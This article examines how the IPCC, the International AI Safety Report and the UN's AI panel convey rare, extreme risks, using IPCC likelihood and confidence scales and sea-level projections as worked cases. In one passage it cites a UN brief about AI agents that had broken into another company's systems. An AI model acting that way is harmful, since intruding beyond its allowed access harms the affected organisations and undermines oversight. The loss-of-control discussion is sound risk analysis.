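# How scientific assessments of AI risk should communicate low-probability extreme outcomes

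## What assessments are asked to say about rare, extreme outcomes

A scientific assessment is a report for decision-makers in which experts judge what the existing evidence shows. Governments commission these reports when a body of research is too large and contested for their own officials to evaluate. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Two newer efforts, the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, do similar work on artificial intelligence.

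Much of what these bodies report concerns changes already under way. Governments also want to hear about low-probability extreme outcomes, meaning outcomes that experts judge improbable but whose harm would be very large. The collapse of an ice sheet is one example. Another is loss of control over AI: scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. (How improbable that is remains in dispute, which is a large part of the difficulty.)

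Researchers who run a study are responsible for the result of one experiment or model. Assessors take the accumulated results, including those that conflict, and judge how strong a conclusion they support together, without producing new evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus among experts about what it supports. An assessment always synthesises evidence, but whether it also forms a consensus depends on who has to agree to the text.

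Unlike an advocacy report, a scientific assessment has to cover the evidence on every side without recommending a policy. Under the IPCC's governing principles, its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy". The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution behind the UN's AI panel, calls for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This means that experts may tell a government how likely a rare disaster is and how bad it would be, but the government decides whether the risk is worth paying to avoid.

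### Who writes, who reviews and who must agree

The IPCC has 195 member governments, although the United States announced its withdrawal in January 2026. Volunteer scientists write its reports. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2018), governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and the elected bureau of each working group picks the authors. Outside experts review the first draft. Governments and experts then review a revised draft at the same time, for at least eight weeks.

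The IPCC is unusual because government delegates then go line by line through the Summary for Policymakers, the short document at the front that most officials will read, until they agree on it. The scientists attend, and any change must be consistent with the underlying chapters. The chapters themselves go through a lighter process that the IPCC (2024) calls acceptance, in which governments agree that the full report is comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line. A delegation can hold up a sentence in the summary for a long time, but it has no absolute veto, because the IPCC's principles provide for explaining differing views, and recording them on request, if delegates can't reach consensus.

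The process is slow. According to IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, the session that approved the last Synthesis Report ended 49 hours late, and an assessment cycle takes five to seven years. But governments find the result hard to disown. Mach, Freeman and colleagues, who compared successive versions of the summaries, describe the process as building joint ownership of current knowledge by scientists and governments. They also found that government review and approval generally make the summaries longer, so cutting what delegates dislike is at most part of what happens.

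The International AI Safety Report works on nearly the opposite principle. More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and they had full discretion over its content. Ultimate responsibility lies with the chair, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Subject specialists read early drafts of the second edition. A consolidated draft then went to an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers accepted comments where they thought it appropriate.

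No government has to agree to anything in the report, and a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer or adviser. Bommasani, one of the 2026 writers, had earlier called the series the best evidence synthesis available for AI policy and argued that it should leave consensus formation to others. A small team with that much freedom can publish a blunt sentence about an extreme outcome within months, but the governments expected to act on it will not have endorsed it.

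The UN panel falls between the two. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years, no more than two sharing a nationality or an affiliation. The Secretary-General drew up the list of members from over 2,600 applications, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, 2026). Governments' role in the text ends with the appointments, since the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to its *FAQ*.

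The panel's members had three months to write the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which appeared in July. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report's account of this process lists no outside review and describes the text as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

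The members worked by "broad consensus", and no member was expected to endorse every point. This is a sensible way to get 40 people from different disciplines to finish on time, but readers cannot tell whether two members doubted a given sentence or fifteen did. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, and want the panel to publish the threshold at which it declares a consensus. The founding resolution does not set one. As Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed operating rules and left the panel to write its own.

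The two AI bodies also share some people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, sit on the UN panel. If both reports describe a rare danger the same way, ministers should not count them as two independent opinions.

### Tails and expected loss

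A probability distribution describes how a total probability of 100% is divided among the values a quantity might have, such as the height of next year's worst flood on a river. Most of the probability usually lies near the middle. The tail is the far end, where the rare and extreme values are.

Tails thin out at very different speeds. On the familiar bell curve they vanish almost at once: a value more than three standard deviations above the average (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread) turns up about once in 740 draws, and one more than five above it about once in 3.5 million. Death tolls from wars and epidemics thin out far more slowly. Suppose, for some hazard, that each tenfold rise in the toll makes the event ten times rarer:

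| Deaths | Chance | Deaths × chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The last column is the expected loss, the average over a very large number of repetitions. In this table, the rarest event contributes exactly as much as the most common one. An assessor who dropped the bottom row as too improbable would leave out a quarter of the total. If the chances fell by a factor of five at each step instead of ten, the bottom row would account for more than half.

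Suppose experts put the chance of a harm that would kill one million people at 0–1%, the range the IPCC calls "exceptionally unlikely". The expected loss is then between zero and 10,000 deaths (1,000,000 × 0.01). A government is considering a safeguard that would remove the danger, and thinks it worth the price if it saves at least 1,000 lives on average. The safeguard meets that threshold if the chance of the harm is at least 0.1%. Because 0.1% is well inside the reported range, the government cannot decide from the range alone whether to buy the safeguard, even if the experts made no mistakes.

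A wider range higher up the scale causes less trouble because the ratio between its ends is smaller, and for rare events that ratio is what matters. In IPCC usage, "likely" means 66–100%, so the expected loss from a harm of 10,000 deaths is between 6,600 and 10,000, a factor of about 1.5. The 0–1% range looks precise because it spans one percentage point rather than 34, but it includes chances of both 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, which differ by a factor of 1,000.

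There are reasonable ways to compare risks other than by expected loss. Many people would fear a 1% chance of losing a million lives at once more than the certain loss of 10,000 over some years, even though the expected loss is the same, because societies recover from the second. This is a reason to examine rare, extreme outcomes more closely, and it makes a probability range of 0–1% even less adequate.

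### Chance and ignorance

The same probability can describe two different situations. If an urn holds 100 balls and one is red, the chance of drawing red is 1%, and no amount of research on the urn will change that. A second urn, also with 100 balls, is sealed. The best available judgement is that there is a 90% chance it has no red balls and a 10% chance it has ten. The chance of drawing red is again 1% (0.1 × 0.1), but looking inside would change it to either 0% or 10%.

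Statisticians call the randomness of the open urn aleatory uncertainty and the ignorance about the sealed one epistemic uncertainty. The difference doesn't affect a bet that has to be placed now, but it matters when deciding whether to pay for research or to wait. If a red ball stands for a million deaths, looking inside the sealed urn would change the expected loss from 10,000 deaths to either zero or 100,000. A government should be willing to spend a good deal to look, but an official who hears only "1%" cannot know that the option exists.

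Most extreme outcomes in climate and AI have no observed frequency from which to estimate a probability. There is only one West Antarctic ice sheet, and nobody can introduce highly autonomous AI a thousand times and count the failures. A probability given for such an event therefore largely reflects what experts do not know.

Assessments often cannot give even a probability such as "nine times out of ten" because of deep uncertainty, which means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. The UN panel's preliminary report lists an example among its evidence gaps. Studies show that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to make bioengineered agents, but the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood".

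As one school of statistics points out, an expert can always give a probability by naming the odds she would accept on a bet. But two equally well-informed experts may name odds a hundred times apart, and an average of the two describes neither one's view. If an assessment leaves the number out, however, readers may conclude that there is no risk. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI tried to prevent that conclusion in its September 2026 brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, which discusses AI agents that had broken into another company's systems. The brief does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

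### False alarm and false reassurance

An assessment can mislead a government into taking costly precautions against a danger that was never going to arise, or into staying unprepared for a real one. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem as an "evidence dilemma," in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Hindsight does not reliably show which error has occurred. If experts correctly estimate a 1% chance of disaster, then 99 times out of 100 it will not happen, and the precautions will look like a waste even though the warning was right.

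Needless precaution and false reassurance also differ in the harm they do. A needless precaution costs money and, for AI, delays benefits in medicine, research and education. Firms and voters feel these losses soon and can tell who caused them, but a later government can usually reverse the policy. The harm from false reassurance comes late, if at all, and may fall on a later government, but it can be enormous and permanent.

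Whether a government should act against a danger depends on the probability of the danger (*p*), the loss from a needless precaution (*C*) and the loss from being caught unprepared (*L*). Acting is the better bet when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If being unprepared is 99 times as bad as taking a needless precaution, the government should act at any probability above 1%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1%.

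Governments will not agree on that ratio, and they have no reason to. A country relying on AI to staff its clinics loses more from a false alarm than one with plenty of doctors, so its *C* is larger and its threshold higher. In a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to models and computing power. Calling an outcome "negligible" without giving a figure imposes one ratio on every reader. A finding of 0–1% avoids that, but government thresholds of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% all fall within that range.

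## How the IPCC grades confidence and likelihood

The 0–1% range comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), a four-page document that the IPCC has used since November 2010. It gave the panel's authors a calibrated language, meaning a fixed set of terms with defined meanings. Without one, chapters on glaciers and farming could both call something "likely" and mean different things.

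The IPCC uses two measures, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, given as a word tied to a numerical range. Confidence is a grade for how well the evidence supports a finding. It is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or any other number. People, including IPCC authors, often confuse the two.

### From evidence to confidence

An author team first assesses the type (observations, experiments, theory, models, expert judgement), amount, quality and consistency of the evidence behind a finding, and rates it as limited, medium or robust. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good work support the same conclusion, and ten papers that all rely on one climate model are closer to one line than to ten.

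Next the team rates agreement across the scientific community as low, medium or high. This may differ from agreement within the team. Consistent evidence does not guarantee agreement, because five small, weak studies can reach the same result without convincing the field.

Author teams then use their ratings of evidence and agreement to choose one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Robust evidence with high agreement belongs at the top of the scale, but there is no formula for the cases in between. Under the rules, one team could grade medium evidence with high agreement as "medium confidence" and another could grade it as "high confidence". If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those two ratings without a confidence level. In every case, the team must write what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account, a passage in the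 chapter that explains how it reached its judgment.

Authors may add a likelihood only if they can quantify the uncertainty, whether from statistics, model runs or a structured survey of experts. Normally their confidence should also be high or very high, so a likelihood that appears alone implies at least high confidence. What they can report depends on how much they know:

| What the authors know | What they report |
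|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly known or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence, where possible |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, where possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range, where possible; otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, including the tails as far as possible |

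Many extreme outcomes belong near the top of this table, where authors cannot give a probability. Loss of control over AI would probably start in the first row, because researchers dispute which processes would lead to it.

### The likelihood scale

The main scale has seven terms. The three marked with an asterisk are optional extras from the Fourth Assessment Report.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
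|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries between likelihood terms as "fuzzy", so the difference between 65% and 67% means little. They also warn authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, because it means the chances are close to even, which is a substantial claim. A team that has no idea of the likelihood should report that its evidence is weak.

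For example, the Sixth Assessment Report found that human activity likely warmed the planet by 0.8–1.3°C between the late nineteenth century and 2010–2019. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) describes the three studies behind this finding. All three compare observed temperatures with those expected from human and natural causes, but they use different statistical methods. Their estimates of human-caused warming are 0.89–1.17°C, 0.92–1.30°C and 0.94–1.22°C.

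The three ranges overlap between 0.94°C and 1.17°C, so the evidence is consistent, and it is stronger because the methods differ. The finding has no confidence term, which under the 2010 rules implies high or very high confidence.

For human-caused warming, the Sixth Assessment Report gave the smallest range, to one decimal place, that contained the results of all three studies it used, which was 0.8–1.3°C. Each study had reported a 5–95% range, to which its own method assigned a 90% probability, so the report could have called the combined range "very likely", but it used "likely" instead. The Fifth Assessment Report had made the same reduction for the warming due to greenhouse gases, and explained that the underlying studies had not captured every source of uncertainty. For instance, those studies relied on uncertain estimates of how much each cause should have warmed the planet, and the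 two research groups corrected for this uncertainty in different ways.

Changing "very likely" to "likely" raises the maximum chance that the true value is outside the range from 10% to 34%. The finding does not divide that 34% between the low and high sides, so someone worried about warming above 1.3°C learns only that its chance is between zero and about a third. The IPCC was right to admit more doubt than the studies did, but a single likelihood term for the middle of a distribution describes its tails poorly.

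### What happens to rare outcomes

The ranges for "unlikely" and every term below it start at zero, so they overlap. An outcome with a 0.5% chance is exceptionally unlikely, extremely unlikely, very unlikely and unlikely. A cautious team could call it "unlikely" and be correct by definition. Because the term gives only an upper limit, an official who reads "unlikely" cannot tell whether the team estimated 30%, or estimated something near 1% and hedged.

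The IPCC's lowest likelihood term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability from 0 to 1%, and the width of that range matters even more when there are several dangers. Suppose an assessment lists ten independent disasters, each "exceptionally unlikely". If each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If each has a one-in-a-million chance, that figure falls to about one in 100,000. The assessment would use the same words in both cases, although a government would prepare for them very differently.

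The scale allows smaller numbers. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors with enough information give a full distribution or a specific range, such as 90–95%, instead of a likelihood term. A team can write "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000" if it can defend that range.

There is also a decent argument for stopping the scale at 1%. Climate scientists rarely have evidence that could distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, and terms for those levels would tempt them to claim more precision than they have. The argument is weaker when experts cannot estimate a probability precisely but can set a lower limit. They may have good reason to think the probability is above 0.1%, for example, and the scale has no term for that judgement.

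### Advice on tails, groups and framing

The 2010 note argues that risk depends on consequences as well as probability, so information about rare outcomes, in the tails of the distribution, "can be especially important". It encourages authors to report on the tails with numbers when possible and qualitatively when not. It does not require this, so a chapter that describes only the likely range does not break any rule.

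Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should present findings of low and very low confidence only for "areas of major concern" and explain carefully why they are including them. A poorly understood catastrophe clearly qualifies, but the default is to leave a low-confidence finding out, so somebody on the team has to argue for including it.

The advice to grade a cause and its effect separately is more useful for extreme outcomes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that warming crosses some threshold, and a 95% chance of a disaster if it does. The overall chance of disaster is 4.75%, or "very unlikely". If a report gives only that figure, readers miss the most practical part of the finding, which is that the threshold is what to watch.

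Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates stay too close to earlier ones. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. Suppose five authors privately put the probability of a danger at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. After talking, they might settle on "very unlikely", which means 0–10% and excludes the 20% estimate. If the five figures are written down, the team has to decide how to handle that estimate. Experts also tend to underestimate the chance that their whole picture of a system is wrong, and averaging estimates within the group doesn't correct this.

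In the note's example of framing, people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, although the two are the same. Authors can report both figures. Mastrandrea and colleagues also mention evidence that readers interpret a likelihood term differently when the consequences seem worse, which is a serious problem for a vocabulary meant to keep meanings fixed.

### From 2000 to the seventh assessment

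In the IPCC's first two assessments, each chapter team described uncertainty in its own way. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment Report, and called for regular revision. A second note followed in 2005.

At that time, confidence levels still had numbers attached. "High confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, so authors had two probability scales that were hard to tell apart. In the IPCC's *Annex A*, which compares the 2005 and 2010 notes, the heads of the panel's three working groups report that each group took a different approach. Working Group I, which covers physical science, mostly used likelihood. Working Group II, which covers impacts and adaptation, mixed likelihood with confidence. Working Group III, which covers cutting emissions, used neither and relied on evidence and agreement instead.

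According to the IPCC's *Review of Principles* (2026), media scrutiny of errors in the Fourth Assessment Report led to an independent review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. In August 2010, the council recommended that the IPCC stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. For example, nobody can give an invented finding such as "coastal towns will suffer serious disruption" an 80% chance of being true until someone has defined "serious". The 2010 note kept the five confidence levels but removed their numbers.

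The IPCC then kept the same rules for the Sixth Assessment Report. As Janzwood explains in *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), the panel wanted the fifth and sixth reports to be consistent.

The IPCC's seventh assessment cycle had not replaced the 2010 guidance note by early 2026. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for two workshops held that February, still cites the note as the basis for confidence statements. It also identifies room for supplementary guidance on particular kinds of evidence. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, helped edit the briefing, but the panel has not endorsed it. By April, physical scientists were meeting in Santiago to work on a first draft, according to the IPCC's *Second Lead Author Meeting of the Working Group I contribution* (2026).

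### What "very unlikely, low confidence" means

The two scales cause the most trouble when they appear in the same sentence. For example, the Fifth Assessment Report judged that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, was likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C (high confidence) and very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence).

Some people think that likelihood and confidence both measure how far to trust a claim, likelihood with numbers and confidence without. If so, "very unlikely, low confidence" is confusing, because the assessors would be giving a chance of at most 10% and then doubting their own figure. Others think that likelihood is the result of a model or a statistical study, and that confidence is how far the assessors trust that result. On this interpretation, the phrase makes sense because it means that a calculation put the chance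 at 10% or less, but the assessors have weak grounds for relying on it.

When confidence is low, the true chance might be well above or below 10%, so a low probability of a dangerous outcome is less reassuring. But a hurried reader could easily take "unlikely" and "low confidence" as two separate reasons not to worry.

Under the 2010 rules this combination should be rare, since a likelihood normally requires high confidence. But casual exceptions create a logical problem even at medium confidence. The IPCC had high confidence that climate sensitivity has at least a 66% chance of being between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. It follows that there is at most a 34% chance of a value outside that range, including above 6°C, and this conclusion should also have high confidence. Yet the IPCC reported only medium confidence about values above 6°C.

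In 2018, Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed attaching confidence to a statement about probability, such as "the chance of more than 6°C is below 10%", rather than to the temperature range itself, as IPCC authors had seemed to do. Authors can then have more confidence in a less precise statement. A witness may be fairly sure that a stranger was in his forties and very sure that he was between 30 and 60. In the same way, authors can have medium confidence that a chance is below 10% and high confidence that it is below a third, without contradicting themselves.

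In the formal version, each level of confidence corresponds to a set of probability distributions that the authors cannot rule out at that level. The high-confidence set contains all the distributions in the medium-confidence set and some others. The probability range for an outcome runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, so the range at high confidence is at least as wide as the range at medium confidence.

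Suppose that authors are considering three distributions for climate sensitivity (the numbers are invented):

| Distribution | Below 1.5°C | 1.5–4.5°C | 4.5–6°C | Above 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 80% | 9% | 3% |
| B | 6% | 72% | 14% | 8% |
| C | 4% | 66% | 12% | 18% |

The statements are consistent once we account for confidence. A medium-confidence assessment can exclude C, so the chance of more than 6°C is 3–8%, or "very unlikely". A high-confidence assessment has to include C, which widens the range to 3–18%. That is too wide for "very unlikely", so the term becomes "unlikely". The middle range is "likely" either way, with a chance of 72–80% at medium confidence and 66–80% at high confidence.

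Under Hill's theory of decision-making, people should demand more confidence when more is at stake. An official choosing the date of the next scientific review could reasonably work with 3–8%, while one approving a nuclear power station on a low coast should plan for 3–18%.

Under the proposal, IPCC authors would still have to judge which distributions to rule out at each confidence level. They would also have to choose which ranges to publish, since a range of 0% to 100% always deserves very high confidence but is useless. The proposal's three authors acknowledge that it would add work for volunteers who are short of time. For extreme outcomes, the mathematics matters less than the habit the proposal would encourage of giving a narrow range alongside a wider one that deserves more confidence.

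Janzwood reports that in 2017 some of the people who wrote the 2010 note suggested that the IPCC drop the confidence scale and grade evidence and agreement together as five levels of "scientific understanding". That would be simpler, but findings still need some sign of how much evidence supports a probability. The IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity was 1.5–4.5°C in 1990 and again in 2013, so the likelihood alone doesn't show that scientists had learned a great deal in between.

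### What kind of probability a likelihood is

In an article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, Dethier raises a different difficulty and finds that the IPCC calculates likelihoods in different ways, so they do not all mean the same thing. The article does not try to refute Helgeson, Bradley and Hill.

Some 90% intervals come from classical statistics, which uses a method that captures the true value 90% of the time over many repetitions. Others come from Bayesian statistics, in which researchers start with a probability for each possible value and update it as data arrive. A Bayesian 90% interval contains 90% of the updated probability. Only the Bayesian figure is directly the probability that the true value lies in the interval, given the data and the starting assumptions.

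The IPCC's finding on human-caused warming draws one range around both Bayesian and classical studies, including a Bayesian estimate of 0.89–1.17°C and a classical estimate of 0.92–1.30°C. Dethier concludes that a published likelihood is best understood as a score for how compatible a claim is with the evidence, according to the best available method. He does not object to pooling the studies, since every method in the field depends on simplifications and none gives the true probability.

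But a government cannot safely multiply a compatibility score by a number of deaths to get an expected loss. Dethier advises extreme care in using these figures in decision calculations. His argument also raises a problem for the nested sets of distributions, which are supposed to represent the authors' own uncertainty. Authors would first have to turn the scores into probabilities they endorse. They already do some of this informally when they reduce "very likely" to "likely". The problem is smaller for probabilities that come straight from expert judgement, as they often do for extreme outcomes, because those are degrees of belief from the start.

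### How authors use the scales

Janzwood counted the calibrated terms in three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019, which covered 1.5°C of warming, land, and the oceans and frozen regions. He also interviewed 14 people, most of whom had helped write the land and ocean reports.

Confidence terms had largely replaced other calibrated terms. They made up 79% of the calibrated terms in the summary for policymakers on 1.5°C, 94% in the one on land and 98.5% in the one on oceans. Likelihood terms were concentrated among physical scientists. In the 1.5°C report, 71% of them came from a single chapter, which had 42% of the report's Working Group I (physical science) authors. A minister who reads only the summaries will therefore see many grades of evidence but few probabilities.

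Low-certainty findings were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. The interviewees defended this by saying that space was short, and one expected governments to ask why the IPCC was telling them things in which it had little confidence. Authors could get such a finding into a summary if policymakers cared about it, but they had to defend it vigorously. This is sensible editing for most topics, but for extreme outcomes it removes the findings for which the 2010 note makes an exception, before any government delegate has asked for a change.

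Authors also disagreed about what the terms meant. Most treated confidence as a mechanical translation of evidence and agreement, but two felt that giving a confidence level committed them personally in a way that describing the literature did not. Most saw a likelihood as a model output whose quality still had to be judged, but one considered "very confident" and "very likely" practically equivalent. The team projecting the future of glaciers had enough data to give likelihoods but chose "medium confidence" because its models were relatively simple. One member admitted that the team had not done this consistently.

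Much of the inconsistency arose because authors worked on evenings and weekends, and some added the uncertainty terms only after they had written the text. Janzwood recommends more training with examples from each author's own field, and pairing every likelihood with a confidence statement about the finding. One interviewee thought that such pairs would confuse everybody. Only two of the 14 interviewees had worked on a Working Group I report, so the physical scientists who use likelihoods most may well understand them differently.

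Climate policy researchers have recently tried to make the grading easier to check. In *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, Miersch and Minx argue that assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of the standards in health science. Medical reviewers use GRADE to rate a body of evidence, typically by looking for bias in the studies, conflicting results, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates and signs that some results went unpublished.

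In January 2026, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues including Mastrandrea, recommended a framework for studies of policies that governments have already tried. IPCC teams would base confidence on systematic reviews, which collect and appraise all the studies on a question by rules fixed in advance, so another team could repeat them. This should work well for questions such as whether carbon taxes reduce emissions, because many governments have introduced one and researchers can compare the results. Researchers can't assemble a similar set of studies for a catastrophe that has never happened.

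## How climate assessments report outcomes outside the likely range

The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would be one such catastrophe. Most of the ice rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves around its edge hold it in place. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that warmer water and air could destroy those shelves. He added that nobody could tell whether the models of the time were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

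The IPCC gave rapid ice-sheet collapse a low probability in its first three assessments, as Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) recount in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*. It called rapid disintegration within a century "unlikely" in 1990, the likelihood of a major sea-level rise from a collapse "low" in 1995, and major loss of grounded ice before 2100 "very unlikely" in 2001. All three reports left rapid ice loss out of their tables of projected sea-level rise.

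Glaciologists then published several observations that their models could not reproduce, and the 2007 assessment concluded that it could not give a probability. The official probability therefore went from low to lower to unknown as research accumulated, which suggests that the early figures deserved less trust than they seemed to.

### Sea-level rise in three assessments

In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 0.18–0.59 m by the 2090s across six emissions scenarios, and 0.26–0.59 m in the one with the highest emissions. It labelled these in its summary table as model-based ranges "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The calculations assumed that ice would keep flowing from Greenland and Antarctica at the rates observed between 1993 and 2003.

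According to the text after the table, the upper ends of the ranges would be 0.1–0.2 m higher if the extra flow grew in step with global temperature. Larger values could not be excluded, and the process was too poorly understood for the assessment to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound. Readers who copied only the table therefore had a maximum of 0.59 m, and missed both the figure of nearly 0.8 m and the warning that even this was not a maximum.

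The 2007 assessment reported the middle 90% of model results without converting that spread into a probability, so its ranges were not "likely ranges" either. Some observers thought it courageous not to give planners a likely range that the science could not support, while others expected confusion because the ranges included only some ice processes. Britain's 2009 national assessment made good use of the warning by developing a separate high-end scenario for contingency planning and for deciding what to monitor.

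The Fifth Assessment Report (2013) went back to likely ranges. In its highest emissions scenario, the sea would likely rise 0.52–0.98 m by 2100. The report dealt with rapid ice loss in a caveat, which appears in the chapter's text, its main table and the summary's table. According to this caveat, only a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest below sea level could push the rise substantially above the likely range. The report had medium confidence that this would add no more than "several tenths of a meter" by 2100.

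The IPCC's caveat gave planners a cause and a rough size for the additional sea-level rise, but no probability that an Antarctic collapse would begin. Few planners seem to have noticed the caveat. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on the 2013 numbers and had no IPCC author to help interpret them. Four tried to allow for extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one gave the caveat as its reason.

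Four of the five assessments also assumed that the likely range had a 90% chance of containing the true value, when "likely" in the IPCC chapter meant about 66%. The mistake is understandable, because the IPCC had relabelled a 90% range as "likely", as it did for the same report's finding on warming from greenhouse gases, and explained this in a footnote to the summary. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends, a planner who made this mistake would put the chance of exceeding 0.98 m at 5% instead of 17%. Five assessments are a small sample, but specialists wrote them, and most other readers will have been less careful.

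In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 0.63–1.01 m for global sea-level rise by 2100 under its very high emissions scenario (medium confidence). It added that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100, and 5 m by 2150, "cannot be ruled out" because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets (low confidence). A dashed curve in the summary's sea-level chart shows this possibility. The main table in the underlying chapter gives a separate low-confidence range of 0.63–1.60 m by 2100.

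| Assessment | Range for the highest emissions scenario | Meaning of the range | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m | Middle 90% of model results, with no likelihood | Excluded from the range; the text adds 0.1–0.2 m and gives no upper bound |
| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m | Likely | A caveat allows for several tenths of a metre more |
| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m | Likely | A separate low-confidence range and curve; approaching 2 m "cannot be ruled out" |

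The three assessments used different emissions scenarios and starting periods, so their numbers are only roughly comparable. The change in presentation is clearer, since a planner who copies the main table of the 2021 chapter now gets the high-end figures too. Kopp and several co-authors worked on the IPCC's sea-level chapters, so they are partly judging their own design. They acknowledge that researchers still have to find out whether it works.

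### Where the low-confidence figures came from

The 2021 assessment built four probability distributions for sea-level rise, each with a different treatment of the ice sheets. Two came from projects that combine many ice-sheet models. The third came from a single Antarctic model that includes marine ice cliff instability, the hypothesis that once floating ice shelves are gone, tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight and expose more cliffs behind them. The fourth came from an expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts.

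Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published that elicitation as *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They gathered 22 ice-sheet specialists at two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain. The specialists first answered test questions whose answers the organisers knew, so that the organisers could give more weight to people whose ranges contained the truth about as often as they should without being needlessly wide.

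Each specialist then gave low, middle and high estimates (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles) for the processes that add or remove ice in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They also judged how strongly large losses from one ice sheet would be correlated with large losses from another. This correlation affects the tail because the total loss is most extreme when several ice sheets have large losses at once.

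| Warming by 2100 | Ice sheets' contribution, median | Ice sheets' contribution, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.26 m | 0.81 m |
| 5°C | 0.51 m | 1.78 m |

At 5°C of warming, the 95th percentile is three and a half times the median, so the experts thought the outcome could be much further above the median than below it. Adding the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of glaciers brought total sea level rise to a median of 1.11 m and a 95th percentile of 2.38 m.

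For the likely range, the IPCC used only the two distributions based on many models, and took the lower of their 17th percentiles and the higher of their 83rd. For the low-confidence range, it did the same with all four. Adding the ice-cliff model and the elicitation left the bottom of the range at 0.63 m and raised the top from 1.01 m to 1.60 m.

Without the elicitation, the wider range would have relied on one disputed model. Bamber's experts could also consider processes that no model represents well. But they had read much the same literature as the modellers, so their judgement is not fully independent evidence. Answering test questions well also does not prove that an expert can foresee an unprecedented collapse.

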